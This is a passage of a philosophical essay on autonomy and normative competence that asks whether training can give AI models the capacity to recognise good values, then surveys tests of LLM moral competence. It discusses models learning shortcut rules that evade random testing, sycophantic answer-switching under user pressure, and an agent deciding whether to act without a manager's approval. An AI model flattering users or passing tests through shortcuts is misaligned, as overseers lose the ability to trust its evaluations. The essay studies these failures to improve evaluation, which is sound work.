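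Stoljar also attributes the change to Benson's wish to keep autonomy distinct from responsibility. Critics accuse competence theories of confusing the two. Benson's early work is open to this charge because his dissertation used the same two conditions to explain both free action and responsibility, which it described as liability to a certain kind of criticism. But ignorance of a standard can excuse people without making them less self-governing. The tourist is not to blame for wearing her shoes in the shrine, and it would be odd to say that she had stopped governing herself.

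On Benson's later theory, autonomous agents regard themselves as competent to answer for their conduct by standards they think others might appropriately apply to them. Stoljar objects that the student may meet this condition too, since she can be quite confident in answering to the norms of fashion.

### Knutzen's case for keeping the capacity

Few philosophers defend theories like Benson's early one as accounts of autonomy, although Knutzen notes that the parallel view of responsibility is much better developed. In *The Trouble with Formal Views of Autonomy*, Knutzen gives three arguments that autonomy requires normative capacities, mainly against procedural theories. Many of these criticisms also apply to Benson's later theory, which replaces the capacity with an attitude.

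One argument links autonomy to responsibility. People admire or criticise others for how they use their autonomy, and they generally think it worse to interfere with an adult's risky choice than with a child's. Both attitudes seem to assume that autonomous people are answerable for the results of their choices. A procedural theory can explain why a choice reveals what someone cares about, but Knutzen thinks answerability also requires normative capacities. He compares people who lack them to blindfolded dart throwers, whom it makes little sense to criticise for missing. He also asks readers to imagine a precocious seven-year-old who wants to do something dangerous. Learning that she is sensitive to the reasons bearing on her choice would do more to justify letting her go ahead than learning that she has a settled outlook of her own.

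This doesn't fully answer the charge that capacity theories confuse autonomy with responsibility. Knutzen holds that the two are distinct because autonomy requires responsibility and may require more. The tourist, however, seems autonomous without being responsible for the offence she causes. A defender of the view could say that she is autonomous in deciding to visit the shrine but less so in offending the worshippers, which she didn't know she was doing.

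That reply depends on the idea that ignorance reduces autonomy, which Knutzen defends next. In an example from Michael McKenna, Tal wants to help his sick friend Daphne and gives her poison from a mislabelled container. McKenna thinks Tal acts autonomously because he follows his own principle of trying to help people who suffer innocently. Knutzen replies that people in Tal's position want to help their friends, not merely to try, so the wrong label deprives him of control over what he is doing. If ignorance of facts can reduce autonomy, it seems arbitrary to deny that ignorance of values can. A woman who knows that smoking may kill her, but has no idea what is good for her or why that gives her a reason to stop, seems as ignorant as one who has never heard of the risk.

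A procedural theorist could answer that the label defeats an aim Tal already has, whereas mistaken values help determine what a person's aims are. According to Knutzen, Killmister holds that false factual beliefs tend to impair autonomy and that false values do not. This answer works well for someone who simply wants to be thin, but less well for Benson's student, who presumably wants to be worth something and has a false belief about what that takes. Her mistake defeats her aim much as the label defeats Tal's.

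The remaining argument is about why autonomy matters. People generally think autonomy is worth promoting. Parents, for instance, want their children to have good options and to be able to appreciate them. It is less obvious why anyone should want to promote reflective endorsement for its own sake. People also think they should respect others' autonomous choices, even very foolish ones, and this is easier to justify if the person choosing can see what is at stake.

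One objection is that an ability to respond to reasons is worth little to someone who never uses it well. Knutzen suggests that the ability is valuable as an opportunity, which people can waste like any other. He also considers a hybrid view on which autonomy involves two ideals, having the ability and exercising it well, and the right to be left alone depends only on having it. Christman worries that such theories would give people less protection from interference the less competent they were. Knutzen answers by attaching the right to a threshold of competence, which could be fairly low, so that differences above it need not affect anyone's rights.

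The three arguments don't show that normative capacities are the only thing worth respecting. Knutzen accepts that we have powerful reasons to honour the known wishes of an unconscious Jehovah's Witness who would refuse a blood transfusion, and that a theory of authenticity can explain those reasons. They do not seem to depend on whether she can recognise correct values. The argument from ignorance is probably the strongest, since it starts from a premise that many procedural theorists already accept.

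### Stoljar's version

Stoljar kept the idea of normative competence and took a clearer position on whose norms count. Her *Autonomy and the Feminist Intuition* (2000) begins with the intuition that preferences influenced by oppressive norms of femininity cannot be autonomous. Her test case comes from *Taking Chances*, Kristin Luker's study of women who had access to contraception and knew how to use it, but had unwanted pregnancies and then abortions. Luker argued that the women were not acting irrationally, because they had weighed the pros and cons of contraception and decided to risk going without it.

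Lee explains that the interviews also revealed some of the norms behind these calculations, including that it is unseemly for a woman to plan for sex, that having children makes her more worthy, and that she may have to prove her fertility to get a husband. Stoljar argues that the women could meet all the usual procedural conditions, such as having coherent preferences and endorsing them. In her view they still lack autonomy because they have internalised something false and so "do not have the capacity to perceive it as false".

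By this standard, Benson's student is no longer a puzzle, because it doesn't matter how well she applies a false norm. But Killmister finds it unclear whether Stoljar objects to the norms because they are false, because they are oppressive, or only when they are both. Killmister also accuses Stoljar of begging the question, because if being autonomous simply means being free of such beliefs, the theory cannot explain how they damage autonomy.

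The accusation would be fair if Stoljar relied only on the falsity of the beliefs. But she also claims that an internalised norm can prevent a woman from seeing the reasons against it, which is at least the beginning of an explanation. Still, a false belief alone does not show that she cannot see those reasons. People sometimes hold a mistaken view for years and give it up in an afternoon when a friend questions it. Benson himself came to think that Stoljar's approach restricts autonomy too much, according to the PhilPeople abstract of a 2014 chapter.

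### The macho male

Lee objects that Stoljar's theory also denies autonomy to oppressors. Lee's example is Diana Meyers's "unregenerate macho male", who dominates his wife, sometimes beats her to remind her of her place, and respects himself for it. He has absorbed sexist conventions so completely that he cannot see his own cruelty. He therefore lacks normative competence, and Stoljar seems committed to saying that he is no more autonomous than the women in Luker's study.

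Lee finds this implausible because the man has much more freedom to live differently. If he stops beating his wife, other men may think him soft. A woman who insists on contraception may get a reputation for sleeping around and lose her chance of marriage. Society also permits the man to control his wife, while it permits others to control the woman. On Lee's view, these differences in social standing make the man more autonomous than the woman and more liable to blame.

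The comparison gives good reason to think that autonomy depends partly on social circumstances, but less reason to think that competence is unnecessary, since Lee agrees that both the man and at least some of the women lack it. A theory could require competence and also take account of what a person would lose by making certain choices. On that theory, the man and the women would have the same defect in their understanding, but he would have more power over his life. Lee's objection is therefore strongest against a theory on which autonomy consists only of competence.

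### What an onlooker can infer from a choice

Elizabeth Sperry, in *Dupes of Patriarchy* (2013), challenges Stoljar on different grounds, by asking how anyone could know that a particular woman lacks autonomy. She also criticises Anita Superson, who argues that some women under oppression act on "deformed" desires that are not their own. Sperry describes six ways a choice can relate to such desires and argues that they do not all affect autonomy in the same way. To tell them apart, an observer needs to know how a woman made her decision, in her own circumstances and over time. Sperry objects that Stoljar and Superson rely on generalisations instead.

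Luker's interviewees show why this matters. One woman might risk pregnancy because she believes that only fertile women are "real women". Another might think this is nonsense but take the same risk because she knows that the men she could marry believe it, and women at the time had strong economic reasons to marry. She understands the norm and is making the best of a bad situation. One interviewee had stopped using contraception because the burden of responsibility kept her from enjoying sex. Lee reports that Sperry interprets this as a protest against deformed desires.

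Stoljar's theory can allow for such differences, because it assesses the norms behind a choice. Killmister illustrates this with Meredith, who decides to get breast implants after her partner says he would find her more attractive with larger breasts. Her decision might be autonomous even on Stoljar's view, if her reasons were neither false nor oppressive. So Sperry's argument counts against confident verdicts about the women in the study more than against the condition itself.

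Sperry concludes that the need to examine inner decision-making favours a procedural or weakly substantive theory. That doesn't seem to follow, because an onlooker can't tell whether a woman reflectively endorses her choice any more easily than whether she can recognise the reasons against it. Autonomy may also require a capacity that is hard to detect.

Good choices are no easier to interpret. If Benson's student gives up her beauty treatments, she may have realised that her worth never depended on them, or her friends may have begun to admire a more natural look. An onlooker would learn more by seeing whether she resumed the treatments if the fashion changed back.

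## Whether training could produce the capacity

People do not choose the upbringing that teaches them right from wrong. Wolf accepts this, and in her 1987 paper she concludes that responsible agents may "need simply to be a certain way", whether or not they had any control over becoming that way. If she is right, an AI model that has the capacity does not fall short merely because a company built it and decided how to train it.

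Sider, in *Wolf on Freedom*, describes the result as an asymmetry between "good brainwashing" and "bad brainwashing", in which JoJo's upbringing took away his freedom and Sider's own did not, solely because JoJo's was morally incorrect. Training good values into a model may still not be enough, because a person can have good values without being able to recognise what makes them good. Suppose a father teaches his daughter always to keep her promises and punishes her whenever she asks why. Years later she borrows a neighbour's gun and promises to return it on Friday. She does so, even though he has just threatened to shoot his wife.

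Keeping promises is a good value, but the daughter cannot see when the reasons for keeping them no longer apply. On Sider's definition, one thing controls another if the first causes the second and would have caused something different if the first had been different. Her promises control what she does, but the reasons for keeping them do not. So Wolf's argument is consistent with training producing the capacity, but it does not follow that training in good values would be enough.

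### Manipulated agents

Some philosophers think an agent's history matters more than Wolf allows. In an example by Alfred Mele, Ann is an exceptionally productive philosopher and Beth is a less driven colleague. Their dean hires psychologists, who decide that Ann's productivity comes from her values. The dean also hires brainwashers, who secretly give Beth the same values and remove any that compete with them. Beth now works late, as Ann does. Many readers feel that Ann is acting on her own values and Beth is not, although they are now alike in the relevant respects.

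Mele concludes that adults are responsible only if their values do not have this kind of history. *Implanted Desires, Self-Formation, and Blame* argues instead that how people acquired their values is largely irrelevant to their responsibility. A common explanation of what went wrong for Beth is that the treatment bypassed her capacities for controlling her own mental life. *On the manipulator-focused response to manipulation cases* calls this a bypassing view.

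A treatment can bypass only capacities that someone already has, and a model has none when pretraining begins. A toddler is the closer human comparison. In *On Manipulated Agents and History-Sensitive Compatibilism*, Michael McKenna argues that Mele's requirement for adults must be paired with a different theory for agents who are just starting to develop, one that does not depend on their history. Beth's case would be more relevant if a developer took a finished assistant that had always put patients' privacy first and retrained it to put the clinic's income first.

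Christman's test is whether an agent would have resisted the development of a value. It has the same difficulty, because an untrained model cannot resist anything. A trained model might be able to assess a description of its own training, but that training would have shaped the assessment. Wolf says much the same about people, whose upbringing produces the "I" that steps back to question it.

In another of Mele's examples, the goddess Diana assembles a zygote atom by atom because she has worked out that it will grow into Ernie, a rational and self-controlled man who will perform a particular act thirty years later. If Ernie is not responsible for the act, it is hard to see why anyone in a deterministic world would be. Diana's case is closer to building a model than Beth's, because Diana designs Ernie from the start and doesn't override any values he already had. But no developer has foresight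 like Diana's, and a defender of Wolf could say that her plan makes no difference to Ernie's responsibility if he can see what he ought to do and do it.

Fischer and Ravizza (2000), in *Replies*, add that people are responsible only if the process that produces their conduct is their own, which requires them to have taken responsibility for it. They must also see themselves as responsible. Mele objected with the case of Phil, a philosopher who has decided that nobody is responsible for anything but still cares about other people and acts accordingly. Fischer and Ravizza answer that Phil is not an apt target for resentment or gratitude, because he does not see his behaviour as an exercise of freedom. By this standard, a model trained to describe itself as a mere tool would presumably fail. It is less clear that a model trained to write "I take responsibility for this" would pass, because the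 sentence would also be a product of training.

Michael Bratman's objection to Fischer and Ravizza's theory is the most useful one here. He imagines that a neurosurgeon secretly operates on his brain and gives him new desires that are strongly responsive to reasons. The surgeon has wronged him, but Bratman thinks she may still have created a responsible agent. Fischer and Ravizza point to cases where history clearly matters, such as two people who are equally out of control from drinking when only one is responsible for being drunk. They think it would be odd if history mattered only when people were unable to respond to reasons.

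Those who raise concerns about manipulation may be right about responsibility. But Bratman's example assumes that surgery could produce the ability, and the dispute is about whether the recipient would then be responsible. Concerns about manipulation therefore bear on whether the values of a model with a tracking capacity would be its own, and they leave open whether training can produce that capacity.

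### A thousand labels

Suppose a developer trains a clinic's assistant on 1,000 requests for medical records, and the right answer always depends on whether the patient has consented. Raters label each request "release" or "refuse", and the assistant gets a point whenever its answer matches the label. The raters label 950 requests correctly. The other 50 come from people who want their spouses' records but don't have their spouses' consent. The raters label all 50 "release" because they believe married people should have no secrets from each other.

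An assistant that copies the raters scores 1,000 out of 1,000, while one that tracks consent refuses the 50 spouses and scores 950. Training therefore pushes the assistant toward the raters' mistake. A test on new requests would not expose the problem if the same raters labelled them. On 200 new requests with the same proportion of spouses, the assistant that copies the raters would score 200 and the one that tracks consent would score 190.

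Random mistakes by raters would do less damage than a prejudice they shared. If tired raters had pressed the wrong button 50 times with no pattern, an assistant could match those labels only by memorising them, which would not help it with new requests. An assistant that tracked consent would match about 95% of the labels on new requests, and no other assistant would do better on average.

Now suppose the raters label all 1,000 requests correctly. An assistant that has learned to predict the raters and one that tracks consent both score 100%, so the score can't make training favour one over the other.

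Many other rules would score just as well. Suppose 20 yes-or-no facts describe each request, such as whether the patient has signed a form and whether the person asking is a doctor. There are then 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, possible requests. If the 1,000 training requests are all different, the labels don't determine the answers to the other 1,047,576, so 2^1,047,576 rules fit the labels perfectly. Almost all of these rules give nonsensical answers outside the training requests, so if a model learns a sensible one, something besides its score must explain why.

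JoJo's father could use the same method by having his officials label 1,000 arrests "just" or "unjust" according to whether the prisoner had displeased him. Training would then give him an assistant that approved the arrests he liked. The program would compute the loss and adjust the parameters exactly as it did for the clinic. The method works equally well with good and bad labels, so a perfect score is no evidence that a model can recognise what is good.

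This doesn't show that training cannot produce the capacity, because a similar argument would apply to children. Jo the First raised his son by setting an example and giving him special attention, as kind parents do. If a method that can instil bad values could never produce the ability to recognise good ones, no human upbringing could produce it either. But children learn from more than their parents' verdicts. For example, a girl who hits her brother hears him cry even if her parents approve of hitting.

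### What else decides which rule a model learns

Besides its labels, a language model learns from the enormous amount of text it processes before post-training, including court rulings on forged consent forms and stories about patients who discover that a relative has read their file. A model that somehow represents consent should predict such passages better than one that detects only the word "consent". Post-training might then only have to link the assistant's refusals to a distinction the model has already learned, and 1,000 labels could be plenty.

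Pretraining makes it hard to produce a model as sheltered as JoJo. When Faraci and Shoemaker taught the case, their students found it very hard to believe that JoJo could not recognise that torture is wrong, so the teachers had to describe his country as an island cut off from the outside world, with a press full of propaganda. A developer who wanted such a model would have to isolate it just as thoroughly by filtering its pretraining text.

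An ordinary model is more like JoJo in the version of the story where he spends a year abroad, learns how decent leaders behave, and goes on torturing people when he comes home. Pretraining rewards a model equally for predicting a slaveowner's defence of slavery and an abolitionist's reply. Pretraining may well give a model the understanding of other people's norms that Russell considers enough for responsibility. But Wolf requires an ability to appreciate the reasons behind those norms and be moved by them, and a low prediction loss does not show that a model has this ability.

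Simplicity also matters, because neural networks tend to learn rules that are simple for them to compute. This can favour the right rule, since a single principle about consent covers thousands of different requests and is easier to learn than a long list of exceptions. But shortcuts are often simpler still. The rule "refuse if the request mentions a record and another person's name" does not depend on consent. The rule "follow consent, but always release to a spouse" is only slightly more complicated than following consent, and it earns 50 extra points in the example.

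Training on more varied cases is more likely to expose a shortcut. Suppose a shortcut gives the wrong answer to 1 in 100 requests of the kind the developer collects. The chance that 1,000 randomly chosen requests include none that it gets wrong is 0.99^1000, or about 1 in 23,000, so training will almost certainly penalise the shortcut. If it fails on only 1 request in 10,000, the chance is about 90%, and training will probably not penalise it. Developers can make such failures more likely to appear in training by deliberately writing unusual cases.

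But someone has to label the unusual cases correctly. If the same raters labelled 1,000 more requests from spouses, their labels would strengthen the assistant's mistake. Pretraining, simplicity and variety make it possible for a model to learn the right rule. They help least when the raters share a mistake, because the labels then reward the wrong answer in the cases that would distinguish the two rules.

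### Mathematics has a checker

In mathematics, developers can use a training signal that does not depend on what raters believe. A proof checker is a program that tests whether every step of a proof follows by fixed rules. Developers can reward a model whenever the checker accepts its proof, even if every expert expected the theorem to be false.

A recent result shows how much difference this can make. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether some choice of "true" and "false" for the variables in a certain kind of logical formula makes the formula true. Under the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the time needed to solve it must grow exponentially with the number of variables. Many other results assumed the hypothesis, and many raters labelling claims about 3-SAT would probably have marked a faster method as an error. An AI system at OpenAI refuted the hypothesis in work released on October 26,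 2026 (The New York Times, 2026, *How AI just blew up a key tenet of computer science*). According to Lance Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (October 2026), the work included a machine-checked proof in the language Lean, and researchers posted simpler proofs within days.

People still have to decide whether the formal statement in such a proof captures the question they meant to ask. After that, whether the proof passes does not depend on anyone's opinion.

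There is no exact equivalent for value, but there are partial substitutes. Some moral mistakes rest on factual ones, and a model can learn from data whether a painkiller is addictive, though not how much risk of addiction is worth taking to relieve a dying man's pain. A program could also check for inconsistency, such as a model condemning a lie in one case and approving the same lie in another where only the names differ. But JoJo may be perfectly consistent. Practice with proofs might also make a model better at following moral arguments, but a model that reasoned validly from JoJo's premises would still reach his conclusions.

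Another approach is to ask more people. If five raters judge independently and each is right 80% of the time, their majority is right about 94% of the time. The improvement depends on their making different mistakes. Adding more slaveowners to a panel in the 1850s would not have corrected their shared mistake about slavery. Including the people a decision affects should help more, since enslaved people could have told the slaveowners what they were missing. But the developer still has to decide whose objections count, and someone like JoJo's father would leave out his prisoners.

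Wolf assumes that there are standards of value, but these could exist without a moral proof checker to apply them. People had no such checker when they came to see that slavery was wrong, so the lack of one does not make the capacity impossible to produce. But without one, developers cannot reliably reward a model for being right when they themselves are wrong.

### Could a model respond to reasons at all?

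Some philosophers would say that none of this matters, because no training could enable a machine to respond to moral reasons. Semler (2025) argues in *Moral Agency without Consciousness* that a machine could, at least in principle, do so even without feelings or experiences.

In Semler's example, Aleks can take a quick path home and injure a bystander, or take a slower path and injure no one. To respond to moral reasons, he has to notice the danger to the bystander, treat it as counting against the quick path, and let it affect his choice. His choice must also depend on the reasons, so that he would act differently if the reasons were different. Semler argues that none of this requires feelings, although they often help people do it. Someone can read about a rights violation, give it weight, and act on it without feeling anything in particular.

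Semler also distinguishes responding to reasons from understanding them. A person might give every consideration the weight a moral rulebook assigns to it without understanding why. Drawing on the philosopher Alison Hills, Semler describes moral understanding as a set of abilities, such as explaining in one's own words why an act is wrong and drawing the right conclusion in a similar case. The promise-keeping daughter would lack the second ability.

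One objection is that nobody could program a machine to make moral judgments because no set of rules captures morality. Semler replies that this would be a problem with how people program machines, unrelated to consciousness. It is also less of a problem for a trained model, since nobody has to write down a complete set of moral rules to train one. Semler does not claim that existing systems have these abilities, and expects them to be difficult to build.

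Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, denies that language models respond to reasons. His argument covers all models that use the transformer, the design behind most current language models. These models often pick each token partly at random, and Keshet argues that this randomness does not amount to choice. Wolf would agree, since she sees no value in being able to choose on no basis. Keshet also argues that models learn statistical correlations from text, and that a model governed by correlations is not governed by reasons.

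That second step is weaker. Keshet uses a model's training task to infer what the model has learned, but many different rules can earn the same score on that task, so the score cannot show whether the model has learned to track reasons. Describing a model statistically also does not rule out describing it in terms of reasons. A complete account of Rose's brain might mention only cells and chemicals, and on Wolf's view Rose could still recognise that she ought to be grading papers. Keshet also says that sampling plays no part in training. This is true of pretraining but not of reinforcement learning, which scores responses that the model has sampled.

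Keshet has a better argument, based on how models behave. He says that a model may state in one conversation that people ought to keep their promises and justify breaking them in another, with no capacity to reconcile the two. If a model switched sides just because the user wanted it to, that would be good evidence that reasons were not guiding it. But both answers might be right, if the first promise was to visit a sick aunt and the second was to return the neighbour's gun. Researchers can investigate whether models switch for good reasons, and Keshet's argument about transformers does not settle that question.

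Keshet's remaining objection is that a model's words have meaning for the people who read them but not for the model, which cannot regard its outputs as its own or commit itself to them. He compares the words to a thermometer reading. A reading of 22°C is about the temperature only because people interpret it that way, and if it is wrong, the thermometer has malfunctioned but has not made a mistake. This objection does not depend on how models behave.

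A thermometer tracks temperature even on days unlike any before, but it recognises nothing. So for an agent to recognise a reason, its output must do more than vary with the relevant fact. Semler's account supplies part of what is missing, because Aleks weighs the bystander's injury against the convenience of getting home early, which a thermometer cannot do. If a model did this reliably in new situations, Semler would probably say that it was responding to reasons. Keshet would still ask whether the reasons meant anything to the model. Better training might produce the weighing, but it is hard to say how training could make reasons mean something to a model, or what result would show that it had.

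Keshet's demand also goes beyond Wolf's stated requirements, since Wolf offers no theory of what gives thoughts their meaning. A defender of Keshet could answer that Wolf didn't need one, because she was writing about people and could assume that their thoughts meant something to them.

Fenoglio (2026), in *Asymmetric Communication*, argues that it is a mistake to look for any capacity inside a model. On this view, making a commitment means holding a position in a social practice where others can challenge what one says and impose consequences. Fenoglio holds that no level of ability gives a model that position, but leaves open whether future institutions could. This may be right about commitments, but someone can have a capacity without having the social position to exercise it publicly. In many places, courts once refused to hear an enslaved woman's testimony against a white man, though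 she could still see that he had wronged her.

In *Artificial Persons*, Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026) take a position between Semler's optimism about what is possible and Keshet's denial. They think an AI system without feelings could in principle have what the political philosopher John Rawls called the two moral powers. These are, roughly, the ability to understand and act on fair terms of cooperation, and the ability to form and pursue one's own view of what makes a life worthwhile. In their view, current systems have neither power, and the powers will not appear by themselves as models improve. Developers would probably have to deliberately design and train for them.

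One of their reasons is that the moral powers belong to a person over a complete life, whereas a copy of a model may run for only a few minutes. Wolf does not mention a minimum lifespan, but she thinks it matters that JoJo cannot correct his values, and correcting one's values usually requires the correction to last. Suppose a patient convinces the clinic's assistant on Monday that it should not show her file to her husband. If the assistant has no memory of the conversation and nobody retrains it, it will make the same mistake with another patient on Tuesday.

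### When the developer's norms are the only ones

Benson's early account looks easier to satisfy, at least if competence means competence with the norms of a particular domain. Suppose the developer decides the clinic's norms and the raters apply them faithfully. Then the 50 labels for spouses are correct, and the assistant that releases those records is following the norms. The assistant that tracks consent has failed to learn one of them, so its 95% score reflects incompetence.

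Benson also requires agents to appreciate the norms they apply, so matching the labels would not be enough. Perhaps the developer lets spouses see records so that families can help with a patient's care. An assistant that appreciated this purpose would hesitate to send a woman's file to her husband if it showed that she was in hiding from him. An assistant that had only learned to match the labels would send him the file, which might include her new address.

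Benson ties competence to the standards of the people an agent deals with, and a clinic's assistant deals with patients as well as its developer. Pretraining exposes a model to many standards of privacy, including ones patients would recognise, but post-training may reward it only for acting on the developer's. The assistant could then explain accurately why the woman would object and send the file anyway. Benson would need to say whose norms count before calling this a failure of competence rather than just a conflict between two sets of norms. He left the same question unsettled in the case of the student without "the right look".

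Training could also make an assistant less able to meet the condition in Benson's dissertation that free agents' judgments control their conduct. Suppose the assistant, while reasoning about a request, writes that releasing the record would endanger the patient, and then refuses. If raters penalise every such refusal, training will weaken whatever link there was between the assistant's criticisms and its conduct. Developers may have good reason to do this, because an assistant that acts on its own criticisms will also act on mistaken ones. But an assistant that still wrote the criticism but released the record would be further from meeting Benson's condition than before the training.

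## How a capacity could be told from an imitation

Suppose the clinic's assistant has finished training and has so far handled every request for a medical record correctly. A developer needs other evidence to tell whether it tracks consent or follows a shortcut.

*A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models* (Haas et al., *Nature*, February 2026), by researchers from Google DeepMind and several universities, discusses what that evidence could be. According to UAB Reporter (2026), a publication of one co-author's university, the paper distinguishes moral performance, which is producing morally appropriate outputs, from moral competence, which is producing them on the basis of morally relevant considerations. The terms come from linguistics, where Noam Chomsky used "competence" for speakers' underlying knowledge of their language and "performance" for their use of it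 in concrete situations (*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, 2026).

When a person performs well, competence is usually the best explanation. A woman who chats easily in Finnish presumably knows Finnish. An actor who has learned a Finnish part by ear is an exception, but a few unscripted questions would expose him. The facsimile problem arises because a language model may be like the actor, but with a script that covers almost everything anyone has thought to ask. Its training text includes the moral test questions that experts wrote for people, with the answers and commentary. *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* (Henselmans, Prinzhorn and Libert, 2026) also argues, following Haas and colleagues, that nothing in the design of these models guarantees that the process behind a moral answer resembles the reasoning the answer displays.

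Joshua May, a philosopher and co-author of the roadmap, doubts that current systems are morally competent but thinks future ones might be. The roadmap argues that proof of competence would probably be the best evidence that a model will keep behaving well at scale. People would want that evidence before letting a model decide who receives an organ transplant.

### What most tests measure

Most tests of models' moral abilities have measured performance. *Beyond Verdicts*, by Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, surveys 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 that evaluate the ethical competence of language models. All but one assess the models' verdicts on cases, and 52 (75%) compare those verdicts with a reference standard, such as the judgments of crowdworkers or experts.

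Matching a reference standard is weak evidence of competence. Kierans, Dutt and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, explain why by formally distinguishing two tasks. The first is to predict P(j | q, π), the probability that members of a population π would give judgment j on a moral question q. The second is to derive a judgment validly from the principles of some moral theory, applied to the relevant features of the case. A pollster may be able to predict what a town thinks about assisted dying without being able to argue for either side. A high score against crowdworkers' answers shows only this ability to predict. The ability to derive judgments is closer to what Wolf requires, although valid reasoning from JoJo's principles would still fall short.

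Almost all the surveyed researchers also gave models cases in which someone had already picked out the relevant facts. Snoswell and colleagues compare this to doing 99% of the work for the model and testing it on the last 1%. By their count, only Hendrycks and colleagues' *What Would Jiminy Cricket Do?* (2021), which placed AI agents in text-based games, required a system to find the morally relevant details in a raw stream of information. Only three papers tested whether a model could recognize that it needed more information before judging.

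This gap matters for Wolf's and Benson's conditions because recognising the reasons is half of the capacity they describe. A tester who writes "The patient has withdrawn her consent. May you release her file?" gives the assistant the one fact that decides the case. In a working clinic, the withdrawal may be in an email on page 40 of the file, sent two weeks after she signed the consent form, and the person asking won't mention it. *Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025) therefore assesses whether a model finds the relevant features separately from how well it weighs them.

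Reasonable people disagree about most moral questions, so Snoswell and colleagues would drop reference answers for them, which fits Wolf's pluralism. They would instead check whether a model's verdicts fall within an acceptable range, whether it can justify them, whether it treats similar cases alike, and whether its mistakes are reasonable. Mistakes can be especially informative. A careful receptionist might also release a file because the patient's note was ambiguous, but an assistant that releases one because the word "consent" appears in the hospital's letterhead was probably never tracking consent.

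### How many tests it takes

Suppose testers draw requests at random from those the clinic ordinarily receives, and an imitation gets a fraction e of them wrong. The probability that n independent tests all miss it is

(1 − e)ⁿ

If an imitation errs on a fraction e of tests, the chance that testers will see no error in n independent tests is (1 − e)^n. For small e this is close to exp(−en), which falls to 5% when en is about 3, so testers need roughly 3/e tests to have a 95% chance of catching the imitation. That is about 300 tests if e is 1% and about 30,000 if e is 0.01%. With only 300 tests, they would miss an imitation with the lower error rate about 97% of the time.

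Even at an error rate of 0.01%, an assistant that handled a million requests a year would get about 100 of them wrong, and one of those might be a request from a husband whose wife is hiding from him.

The same arithmetic applies to training, so the imitations training is most likely to leave in place are also the ones random testing is least likely to find.

Even these figures assume that the tests are independent. If testers write 300 requests and reword each one 100 times, they have 30,000 prompts but much less evidence than 30,000 independent tests would provide. The figures also apply only to the kinds of request the testers sampled. If none of those requests came with a form signed by the wrong person, an assistant that relies on the words "signed consent" may make no errors, and more tests of the same kind won't reveal the problem. If the clinic then started accepting forms online,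 where it is easy to sign for someone else, the error rate would jump.

Memorised answers cause the same problem. Of the 69 papers in the survey, 66 used fixed sets of cases, and newer models may have been trained on the widely available sets. A model that has memorised a case will get it right whether or not it could have worked out the answer.

### Cases that separate the two

Testers can get much stronger evidence by working out which requests an assistant with the capacity and an imitation would handle differently. Each pass favours the capacity by the ratio of the assistant's chance of passing to the imitation's. If an assistant that tracks consent always passes, and an imitation passes 99.99% of ordinary requests, one ordinary pass favours the capacity by about 1.0001 to 1, which is almost no evidence. It takes about 30,000 such passes to favour it by 20 to 1.

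Suppose the testers suspect that the assistant relies on the words "signed consent", and write requests in which someone other than the patient has signed. Even if the imitation got half of these right by luck, each pass would favour the capacity by 2 to 1. Five passes would favour it by 32 to 1, which is stronger evidence than the 30,000 ordinary passes gave, and ten would favour it by 1,024 to 1.

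Competent agents also make mistakes, so one failure doesn't necessarily rule out the capacity. If an assistant with the capacity passed 95% of these harder cases, nine passes and one failure would still favour the capacity by about 32 to 1. But these ratios all compare the capacity with one particular imitation. An assistant that checks whose name is on the form, and ignores any later withdrawal, would pass all the new cases. Testers have to consider that imitation too, along with any others that could pass.

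Haas and colleagues propose altering familiar problems so that a rote reply would be wrong. One of their examples, mentioned in UAB Reporter, involves artificial insemination and makes a father his child's half-brother. In such a case, a man might donate sperm so that his infertile son and daughter-in-law can have a baby. The son would raise the child as its father but would genetically be its half-brother. The family might have good reasons to hesitate, such as what they would tell the child. But a model that condemned them for incest would be reacting to a resemblance, since nobody commits incest. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) suggests pairs of dilemmas in which the noblest-sounding reply conflicts with the correct action, which should catch a model that has only learned how principled people talk.

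The roadmap also recommends changing one detail of a case at a time, including some that matter morally and some that don't. For example, lying to your wife is usually wrong, but usually fine if you are planning her surprise party, and the day of the week makes no difference. A competent model's verdict should change when the party is added, but not when the day is changed.

Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026), in *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, turn this idea into an experiment. In one scenario, an AI agent monitoring an industrial site detects a chemical leak but has been instructed not to intervene without a manager's approval. They word the scenario in five ways, which should not affect what the agent does. They also vary the threatened harm over five levels, from a contained breach to the poisoning of a wildlife reserve and a nearby school. The agent may start intervening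 at some level of harm, but it should not go back to waiting as the harm gets worse. In other versions, the manager gives permission or the need to act at once disappears, so that one option is better for everyone. They run each model through 3,500 trials of each scenario.

Combining these changes rules out more imitations than any one of them alone. An agent that always waits would behave consistently across the wordings and the levels of harm, but would fail once the manager had given permission. An agent that reacts to alarming words would fail when the wording changed.

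The design also has the advantage that nobody has to know the right answer to the original dilemma. But testers do have to decide which changes matter, which is itself a moral judgment. The clinic's raters, who think married people should have no secrets, would count "the person asking is her husband" as a relevant change and mark an assistant down for ignoring it. Coherence is also compatible with cruelty like JoJo's. Libert and colleagues acknowledge that coherence is only a minimum that a system must reach before anyone can align it with a particular set of values.

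A model's stable answers are informative only if something in the test could have changed them. In *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs*, Kilov, Yanik Guyot and colleagues (2026) have models list the morally relevant features of a case with and without distracting material. They write that a stable list would be little evidence of robustness if the distractions were too weak to affect any model, so they use emotional stories and irrelevant details of kinds that earlier researchers had used to test models. A model that gave the same vague list for every case, such as "harm, fairness, honesty", would also look stable. To guard against this, Kilov and colleagues rely on earlier comparisons with people, which they take to show that models do well on the cases without distractions.

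### Pressing a model to change its answer

Haas and colleagues also propose pressing a model to abandon a sound answer. An assistant that is guessing what the user wants to hear will probably change its answer when the user turns out to want a different one.

Henselmans and colleagues point out that people may legitimately revise a moral position when someone raises a new consideration, and that arguing with someone who never retracts anything is pointless. Testers therefore need to give an assistant both good and bad reasons to change its position and compare the results. Suppose the assistant has refused to give a doctor a patient's file. If the doctor says she is disappointed and thought the assistant was there to help, it should still refuse. If she says that the patient has arrived unconscious and she must know about allergies before giving him penicillin, it should tell her about them.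 An assistant that gives way only to the second appeal is at least distinguishing a reason from a complaint, whereas an obliging one would give way both times and a stubborn one would refuse both times.

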